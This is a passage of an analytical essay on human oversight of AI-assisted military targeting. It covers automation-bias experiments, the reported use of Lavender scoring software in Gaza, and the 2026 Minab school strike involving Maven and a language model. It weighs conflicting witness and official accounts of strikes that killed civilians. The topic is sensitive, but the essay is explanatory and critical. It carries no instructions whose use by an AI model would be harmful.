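Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine operating an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

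The robot agreed or disagreed at random. The first experiment had 135 participants, who met the robot in person or on a screen, and the second had 423, who took part online.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people were right less often than chance after the robot disagreed with them. A friendly, humanlike manner made little difference. Participants whose machine simply gave its opinion in a text box still reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when it disagreed.

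Participants could not check their answers because the symbol had vanished, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. They could not easily find out that the robot was guessing, so these figures don't show that they ignored good evidence. They also felt unsure from the start, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them a sensible reason to defer to it. Their mistake was to believe this on so little evidence, even though the robot had told them it was fallible.

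The participants met two of the three tests of judgment. They had enough time, because the last image stayed on the screen as long as they wanted, and they had the power to refuse, because the robot stressed that the decision was theirs. But they lacked information, so they could do little with their time or power. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion about a target is in much the same position.

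Participants were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they did not give way to the machine blindly. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task "bears no resemblance" to the way armed forces identify threats.

### Nine countries and a military academy

Two other experiments gave people something they could check. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either thoroughly tested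 or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Some of these changes were for the better, and the total includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, so the figure is not an error rate. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

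Knowing more about AI also seemed to help people decide when to change their answers. Among those who had done badly in practice, people who knew little about AI improved their answer only about half the time when they changed it on an algorithm's advice. Those who knew the most did so nearly 70 per cent of the time. But the average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

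For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates account for differences in practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians, but less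 likely to believe it was more accurate than people.

This is the best evidence here that future officers can resist a machine's errors better than civilians do. The result is consistent with military education helping, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy selects its cadets, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. People who can hardly tell the aircraft apart have more reason to accept advice, and five practice rounds measure that ability only roughly.

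The cadets corrected the AI in fewer than 91.7 per cent of rounds, because the figure of 8.3 per cent counts only rounds in which a cadet switched to the AI's wrong answer. There were only two possible answers, so if a cadet's first answer was already wrong, the AI's wrong advice matched it. A cadet who then kept that answer had not switched, so the AI's error went uncorrected without counting as automation bias. The size of the gap depends on how often the cadets started with the wrong answer.

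### Rejecting a machine that is right

A reviewer who distrusts software can also cause deaths, for example by dismissing a correct warning that a building is a school. Kahn and colleagues report that rejecting correct advice was the more common failure in both groups. Cadets did this in 44.4 per cent of all the rounds analysed and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that whatever protected the cadets from following bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

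Kahn and colleagues' own numbers cast doubt on this result. The analysis covers 516 rounds by cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. The advice was right about half the time, or in some 258 rounds. They count 229 rejections of correct advice. If all of these were real disagreements, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, although they had got 77 per cent right during practice. The count therefore seems to include many cases in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

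They also cite the Vincennes, writing that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. That overstates the case, because the crew disregarded a correct altitude, not an identification.

Other research suggests that whether people reject a machine's advice depends on the topic and on who is judging. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers showed 57 computer science students security recommendations drawn from Dutch government reports. The students tended to disagree with advice they believed came from AI. Those who knew more about security were more likely to agree with the recommendations, while knowledge of machine learning made no difference.

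In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military ethical dilemmas, participants were wary of a robot's moral advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Some would still accept information from it. If military reviewers think the same way, they may question software's recommendation on whether a strike is worth the harm, but accept its claim about who or what the target is. Their judgment of the harm would then depend on an identification they had not checked. However, what people say about a machine does not reliably predict whether they will follow it, since Skitka's students underrated their computer and still followed its errors.

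### What reduces the errors, and by how much

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. It used the same flight simulation, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. The students received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the computer against the instruments | 3.84 | 36% |
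| They must check it | 3.31 | 45% |
| They must check it, and people tend to make errors of omission and commission | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the last kind of training, which explained the errors, made a reliable difference. It reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed by about a third compared with the usual training. At these rates, 43 of the 100 wrong targets in the invented example would get through, compared with 64 after the usual training. The explanation had no effect on errors of omission. Students in all groups missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events.

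Telling people to check the computer had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. A military procedure that requires an officer to confirm a target may likewise not make the officer examine it more carefully.

A second crew member did not help with either kind of error. This result is discouraging because armies often rely on several people to approve a target, but it doesn't show that a second review never helps. The two students shared a screen, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. A second reviewer with separate evidence and no other task might do better.

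People who learn a task from software may learn its mistakes too. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they no longer had its help. Removing the machine during an exercise may therefore not show how its users would have judged if they had never used it. It would be safer to let reviewers learn the task from verified cases before showing them where the software fails.

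**Accountability.** In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the computer had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This correlation does not show that holding people accountable would improve their performance, because relying on the computer may itself have made them feel less responsible. The effect of accountability probably depends on whether people have to answer for their approvals as well as their refusals.

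In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested people on planning Tomahawk strikes. Under time pressure, the planners called on the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Using the automation more is not necessarily a mistake. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time and still gave way to a robot whose advice was random. More time helps a reviewer who has other evidence to examine, so in Gaza it matters what evidence officers had, as well as whether they had only seconds for each target, as disputed reports say.

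**Display design.** Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking, and they describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that supports this choice. Pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft did better with accurate advice than with no advice, but worse with wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, displays should show pilots what is happening, not what to do. Such displays protect people from bad recommendations but also deprive them of good ones, which may be far more common.

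Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such methods reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants answered before the robot spoke and often abandoned their answers. Answering first is not enough if people have nothing to support their answer when the machine disagrees. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on display design favours methods that lead users to verify the machine's output independently. They add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding to follow can increase misplaced trust.

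Improving the machine can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the invented list, suppose engineers cut the number of wrong targets from 100 to 20, and the first officer relaxes, so her correction rate falls from 70 to 10 per cent. Wrong strikes drop from 30 to 18, but the officer now catches only two errors in a thousand targets. The new software is preferable on outcomes alone, but anyone relying on the officer as a safeguard should worry that she will miss more errors when the war changes and the software becomes less accurate again.

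### Would trained crews do better?

Students playing a game may have little reason to concentrate. Professionals know their equipment and understand that a mistake can kill someone, so they may check more carefully. The West Point result partly supports this, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

Evidence from experienced operators is less reassuring. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. Kahn and colleagues compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits in a 2024 Georgetown study and found that a system's design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

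Professionals' experience may also be in supervising the machine rather than in doing the task themselves. Hawley and colleagues explain that air-defence operators who supervise an automated system can lose track of the situation, and their own skills can decay. After years of watching software identify aircraft, an operator may have had little practice at identifying them without it.

Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more sceptical either, since a soldier in a Patriot battery who wrongly ignores an alarm may die, while a student in an experiment risks only a poor score. Soldiers are also often tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) studied people looking for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired,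 their detection with the software did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

The experiments also differ from military work in how often the machine fails. Half of the advice in the West Point study was wrong, and Skitka planted 12 errors among 100 events. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in a thousand cases may stop expecting errors. But a targeting team may have photographs, intercepted calls and colleagues who know the area, none of which Holbrook's participants had. The laboratory percentages therefore cannot predict how many wrong targets a real team would approve. Armed forces would have to measure that by testing their own reviewers with their own software and evidence.

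Even such a test could leave out the pressure to agree. The cadets could reject the AI's advice without annoying a commander or slowing an operation, and no one had told them how many aircraft they were expected to identify as hostile. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation may instruct personnel, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Reviewers who follow such procedures may pass on the machine's errors even if they have no automation bias themselves. The experiments vary what people know and how long they have to decide, but hardly vary how free they are in practice to refuse.

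## Lavender in Gaza: approving names that a computer has ranked

Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza the army had them approve suspected militants as targets from a list ranked by software, while superiors shouted at them for more. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, named the software and described how the army used it.

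In this account, commanders gave rough direction by setting the score above which a person became a target and the number of civilians the army was allowed to kill along with him. These limits applied to thousands of people the commanders had never heard of. The Israeli military denies much of this.

### Why the army wanted so many names

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. Until then, Abraham's sources said, the army had bombed people in their family homes only if they were senior commanders. Officers first had to gather evidence of the man's role and find out where he lived and when he was home. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* recounts that, according to sources who spoke to The Guardian, several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser had to sign off. After the attack, the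 army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, too many for its officers to investigate in the old way.

The government also wanted more strikes. Ben Daniel's essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), which calls the war a genocide, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

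Those targets included buildings as well as people. The army had another system for buildings, the Gospel, which it discussed openly. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's statement that AI was helping it select many targets in real time.

### From a score to a strike

Developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned what these people had in common, then scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit involved, had described a similar machine in a book. His examples of incriminating features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Many civilians also change phones and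 move often in a war that displaces most of the population.

Anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential target. At first, officers used the list only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

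For junior suspects, the only remaining human check was that an officer confirmed the target was a man, often by listening to the target's voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake.

Officers then added the name to tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when the man entered his family's home. Three sources said that, to save more expensive bombs, the army used only unguided ones against junior suspects, and that these usually destroyed the whole house.

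Before a strike, officers compared the expected number of civilian deaths with the permitted number. An officer whom Abraham calls A. gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians, where the army could bomb the house if the limit was 15 but not if it was five. According to the sources, the software that estimated how many people were inside was often wrong. On several occasions, nobody checked in real time whether the target was still home, and the army bombed the house after he had left.

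### Where the reported figures come from

Four of the six sources said that Lavender had marked roughly 37,000 people. A senior officer, B., described this number as a peak, since the total changed whenever someone moved the cut-off. B. said the army "took out thousands", and nobody has published a more exact figure for how many people it attacked.

The figure of twenty seconds per check comes from B. alone, who was describing his own routine of several dozen checks a day. Other sources described the same single check without saying how long it took. The Guardian's article contains some of the same quotations, so it does not independently confirm the figure. Twenty seconds is enough to tell whether a voice is male, but a male voice is very little evidence that the man is a militant. B. said the most common error arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.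 Checking for a male voice could not catch that error, even if an officer spent ten minutes on it.

The ten per cent error rate comes from the army's own sample, as the sources recalled it. If the sample had 300 names, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 87 and 93 per cent because of sampling error. The cut-off matters more than this uncertainty. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The invented figures below show the effect a lower threshold can have.

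| Cut-off score | People marked | Wrongly marked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 25% |

If an army took its sample at a cut-off of 80, it would find the software 90 per cent accurate. Lowering the cut-off to 70 would then add 20,000 people, 8,000 of them wrongly, but the army could not detect those errors from the old sample. B. recalled that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers.

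It is also unclear what the army counted as a correct answer. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said they had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in the training data. If the army accepted any tie to Hamas as correct, it could have counted a civilian as a success. The figure also doesn't cover later mistakes about whose phone it was or who was at home. If membership, phone and location were each right nine times in ten, independently, a militant would be at home in only about 73 per cent of strikes.

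### What the military denies

In its 2024 reply to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and require expected civilian harm to be weighed against military advantage case by case.

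The argument resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) present it as evidence that Israel killed civilians intentionally. Ynetnews' *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the film features 24 anonymous people whom the film-makers present as soldiers from Unit 8200. One describes a map on which users could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. He also says that a strike expected to kill 500 was approved, which the IDF calls "completely false".

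In its longer rebuttal, which appears in Ben Kimon (2026), *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the IDF states that AI has never independently selected targets and that binding directives have never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. It also argues that intelligence personnel usually know only the early stages, because operational staff plan and approve the strikes.

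Much of the IDF's account is compatible with what the witnesses describe, because the IDF mostly describes what its directives require and the witnesses describe what people did. An army can require an independent examination and still accept a quick voice check in its place. The accounts are harder to reconcile where the witnesses say the army itself authorised the shortcuts.

The weakest part of the military's case is its denial that any system predicts who is a militant. In 2023, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave a lecture about a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. He did not call the system Lavender, so the IDF could be describing a different tool. But security officials confirmed in a Hebrew article by Ben Kimon for Ynet (September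 2026) that the military uses algorithms to "incriminate" targets, with at least two people involved before any strike. An intelligence officer approves the target, then an operations commander does, subject to the firing policy at the time.

In the same article, a senior military source said that permitted collateral damage is set at graded levels, which depend on the rank of the person approving the strike and reach a few tens of people, never hundreds. This is consistent with the allowances of 15 or 20 civilian deaths that two of Abraham's sources gave for junior militants, but it contradicts sources who said that the army approved more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one battalion commander and about 300 to kill a brigade commander.

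The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* rightly points out that both sides agree the military estimates civilian harm before strikes. Both also accept that officers used software to process intelligence on suspected militants, and that people approved the strikes in some form. They disagree about the limits on that harm, how reliable the estimates were, and what happened near those limits.

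### How reliable are the witnesses?

The witnesses' accounts sometimes conflict. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Other sources said the army approved automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war, and one said the army entered "everyone" into the tracking systems some weeks later. If E. is right, the period in which officers both relied on the list and bombed junior militants in large numbers may have been very short. B. said at one point that the allowance in the first week was 15, and at another that officers attacked "almost without considering collateral damage" that week. Both statements could be true if officers had a limit but rarely counted civilians against it.

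*NAZA* is only partly independent evidence, since Abraham also co-directed the film and may have used some of the same sources. The witnesses have good reason to stay anonymous. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that Israel's culture minister accused the film-makers of treason and that the chief of staff spoke of legal action against those involved. A Washington Post report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, provides separate support, drawing on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It describes automation producing targets much faster, and quotes a researcher who thought the IDF had accepted higher civilian casualties than before.

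In April 2024, the White House said it had not verified Abraham's report, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check such claims without access to the systems, but finds more evidence of speed than of accuracy. There now seems to be good evidence that a scoring system and set casualty levels existed. It is still uncertain how often officers skipped a real examination, and for how long.

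### Who made the six decisions?

| Decision | According to the witnesses | According to the IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | Commanders extended home strikes to all members of the military wing | Members of armed groups are lawful targets, and this policy did not change |
| Place and time | Commanders allowed strikes on homes; tracking software supplied the moment | Professionals plan each strike |
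| Particular person | Software, once commanders had set the cut-off | Authorised intelligence officers |
| Identity | Software, with a check that the target was male | Analysts, by independent examination |
| Expected harm to others | Software estimated it and officers compared it with a fixed allowance | Commanders assess it separately for each target |
| Whether to go ahead | An officer, if the strike was within the allowance | An operational commander |

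If the witnesses are right, the officers who approved names failed all three tests of judgment. They had little time, and they had little relevant information because nobody required them to open the intelligence file. They also had little power to refuse, because superiors expected them to treat Lavender's output much like an order. Adding names was easier than refusing them. One officer said he had put about 1,200 new targets into the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

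The commanders who set the numbers were better placed to exercise judgment. They had the results of the sample, the authority to demand a larger one and at least some days to think. They were also under political pressure to attack more, but a general can resist such pressure more easily than a junior officer with a queue of names.

### Does one decision count for thousands of strikes?

Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. On this view, commanders knew roughly how often the machine was wrong and accepted that, so the errors do not show that people trusted it blindly.

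Making such decisions in advance has some merit. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A fixed limit can also restrain an angry officer. B. complained that when the allowance dropped to five, his team often could not attack because the whole family was at home. Another source argued that analysts should spend their time on senior commanders, since nobody could investigate every junior militant during a war.

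That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Reviewing 37,000 names for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. Half an hour might not be enough to settle every case, and analysts had other work. But they could have looked briefly at the evidence on far more people than the voice check suggests, especially if the army had been willing to strike fewer of them. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch argues that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation. It found that four of Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

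The deeper objection is that accepting an error rate differs from judging a person. A commander who accepts that one name in ten is wrong has not judged which one. Destroying a misidentified man's home brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family. Real militants also differ in importance, but a fixed allowance of 15 civilian deaths is the same for the leader of an anti-tank team as for a recruit with no current role.

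Allowing up to 15 civilian deaths for each of 1,000 targeted men permits up to 15,000 deaths in total, even if no single strike exceeds the limit. Ben Daniel complains that the law applies to attacks one at a time and so reveals almost nothing about the total. The allowance can also permit that total without anyone examining the individual attacks.

American forces have also used casualty numbers, but to determine who had to consider a strike. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, said the figure for a low-level commander was typically zero. An attack expected to kill 15 civilians departed from normal procedure, and he needed special permission for it from the head of Central Command. In the witnesses' account of Gaza, nobody had to think any further about a strike that stayed within the number. The graded levels that the senior Israeli source described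 to Ynet would resemble the American practice if the approving officer really weighed each case.

So the commanders exercised judgment over a campaign, but this amounted to judgment over each use of force only if someone then considered the individual case and was free to depart from the numbers. The IDF says its officers did this for every strike, while the witnesses say that for junior militants they usually did not. Records of past cut-offs, review times and rejected names could largely settle the question, but the IDF has not published them.

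The American directive does not bind Israel, and as Meier reads it, it would not cover similar American software. But suppose an army connected the list directly to armed drones. Under the directive, drones that attacked anyone with a score above 80 would be autonomous weapons and would need senior review, because a class of people is not a "specific target group". If an officer first approved each name after listening to a voice for 20 seconds, the same drones could count as semi-autonomous and avoid that review.

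## The Minab school strike of 2026: reviewing targets at speed with Maven

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States carried out the strike, which killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

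American forces used the Maven Smart System, their main targeting software, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Lavender reportedly gave Israeli officers new names to approve, but at Minab the mistake in the records probably predated Maven. People have argued ever since about whether to blame the data, Maven or those who approved the targets.

### From raw data to a strike order

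The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. The resulting platform puts drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on a single map, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding the platform data from 179 sources.

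Computer-vision models search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. When a user selects an object to attack, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven also generated plans for the units carrying out the strikes, including which munitions to use.

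A person accepts a label, selects an object and orders an attack, and each step may take only a click. The judgment behind each click depends on what the person looked at before clicking.

Maven could improve that judgment by saving time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and three per cent analysing it. If software collects the data, they can think for longer about each target. But commanders can also use the time saved to attack more targets or employ fewer people, and there are signs of both. CSIS cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one with more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also says the first day's total in Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven.

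Maven also includes a large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. The model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. According to CSIS, such models help analysts ask questions about documents, find patterns in thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action.

Reports conflict on whether Claude also proposed targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven as a whole can suggest targets and help personnel rank priorities. The reports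 may conflict partly because they use "suggest" differently. A model that summarises and ranks the files on 1,000 known sites has, in a sense, suggested targets without finding any of them. None of these accounts explains what, if anything, Claude did with the file on Minab.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. The Washington Post examined satellite images for an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022, new walls separated another building, now a medical clinic, from those around it.

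The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019 using a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, although government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

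The New York Times reported that the images used for the target were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the entrances and the play area had appeared. A careful look at them might have raised doubts, if they were sharp enough to show these features.

According to Albergotti's sources, mainly former military officials, such a site would normally have been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. People would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare satellite images in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Under that procedure, the software best able to detect a new wall would run only after a person had become suspicious.

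Commanders could also ask for "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is also unclear whether the vetting took place.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* later cited three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If this is right, the reviewers could have stopped the strike by acting on a warning that the file was out of date, even if nobody knew about the school.

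The strike came on a Saturday morning, when the children were at school. The UN mission found that two cruise missiles had hit the building. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, also reports two missiles and identifies them as Tomahawks. People had chosen the missiles' destination in advance, so the missiles apparently hit what their users had aimed at.

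### How many people died

Early counts were mostly higher than the UN mission's. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) put the total at 175 or more. The highest detailed count comes from Iranian state media, as reported by KEYT. The lowest comes from the human rights group Hengaw, via Iran Prism, a website that accuses the Iranian government of inflating casualty figures.

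| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| UN communication in July, citing information received | At least 168, not a final count |
| Iranian state media | 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults |
| Michigan Public, in March | At least 165 civilians |
| Crootof, in April | At least 175 |
| Hengaw, after three weeks | 58 victims identified by name |

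Hengaw's figure is best read as a minimum, because confirming names one by one is slow, especially in a country at war. The UN mission's figure is probably the best available, because the mission investigated the strike and belongs to neither side. Its total differs from the state media's, and it counts fewer children and more adults. One possible reason is that 168 was originally the total killed, as in the UN's July communication, and some reports later gave it as the number of children.

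### How the official and unofficial explanations changed

At first, neither the United States nor Israel accepted responsibility. According to Futurism, President Donald Trump claimed that Iran had killed its own children, and the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny that AI had played a part. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged on 10 March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Experts told The Washington Post that being next to the compound, or even inside it, did not make the school a legitimate target.

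Within two weeks of the strike, military investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States was at fault and had relied on outdated data. The military then opened a formal investigation and planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian object. Human Rights Watch's charge is easier to support with public information because it does not depend on what anyone knew or intended when they approved the target.

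In an article on 18 March, Albergotti blamed human analysts, who he said had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. He called this an error that AI "would not be likely to make". In April, the legal scholar Crootof blamed the Pentagon as an institution. She grouped Minab with two earlier strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

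In September, Bloomberg published a different account, summarised by EconoTimes and based on people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Bloomberg reported that Maven had taken in the old description of the site and recommended it for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. It also reported that work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars, and that no specialist in civilian harm had assessed the site. It did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack.

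Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts and to decisions about their role. In 2022, the Pentagon started a programme that called for deeper planning before attacks, including up-to-date maps of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Even ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a day, but they could have concentrated on sites next to houses, schools or clinics, or asked why so many of the files were old.

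The March and September accounts both rely mostly on anonymous sources, who may want to protect colleagues, a product or themselves. Bloomberg's sources for the September account were closer to the investigation and had six more months of evidence, so their account deserves more weight on what happened inside Central Command. It accepts that the data were wrong, so it adds to the March explanation more than it contradicts it.

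The official position has changed much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. He later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September. The military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility by then. Officials maintained that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he too believed a person had made the final decision.

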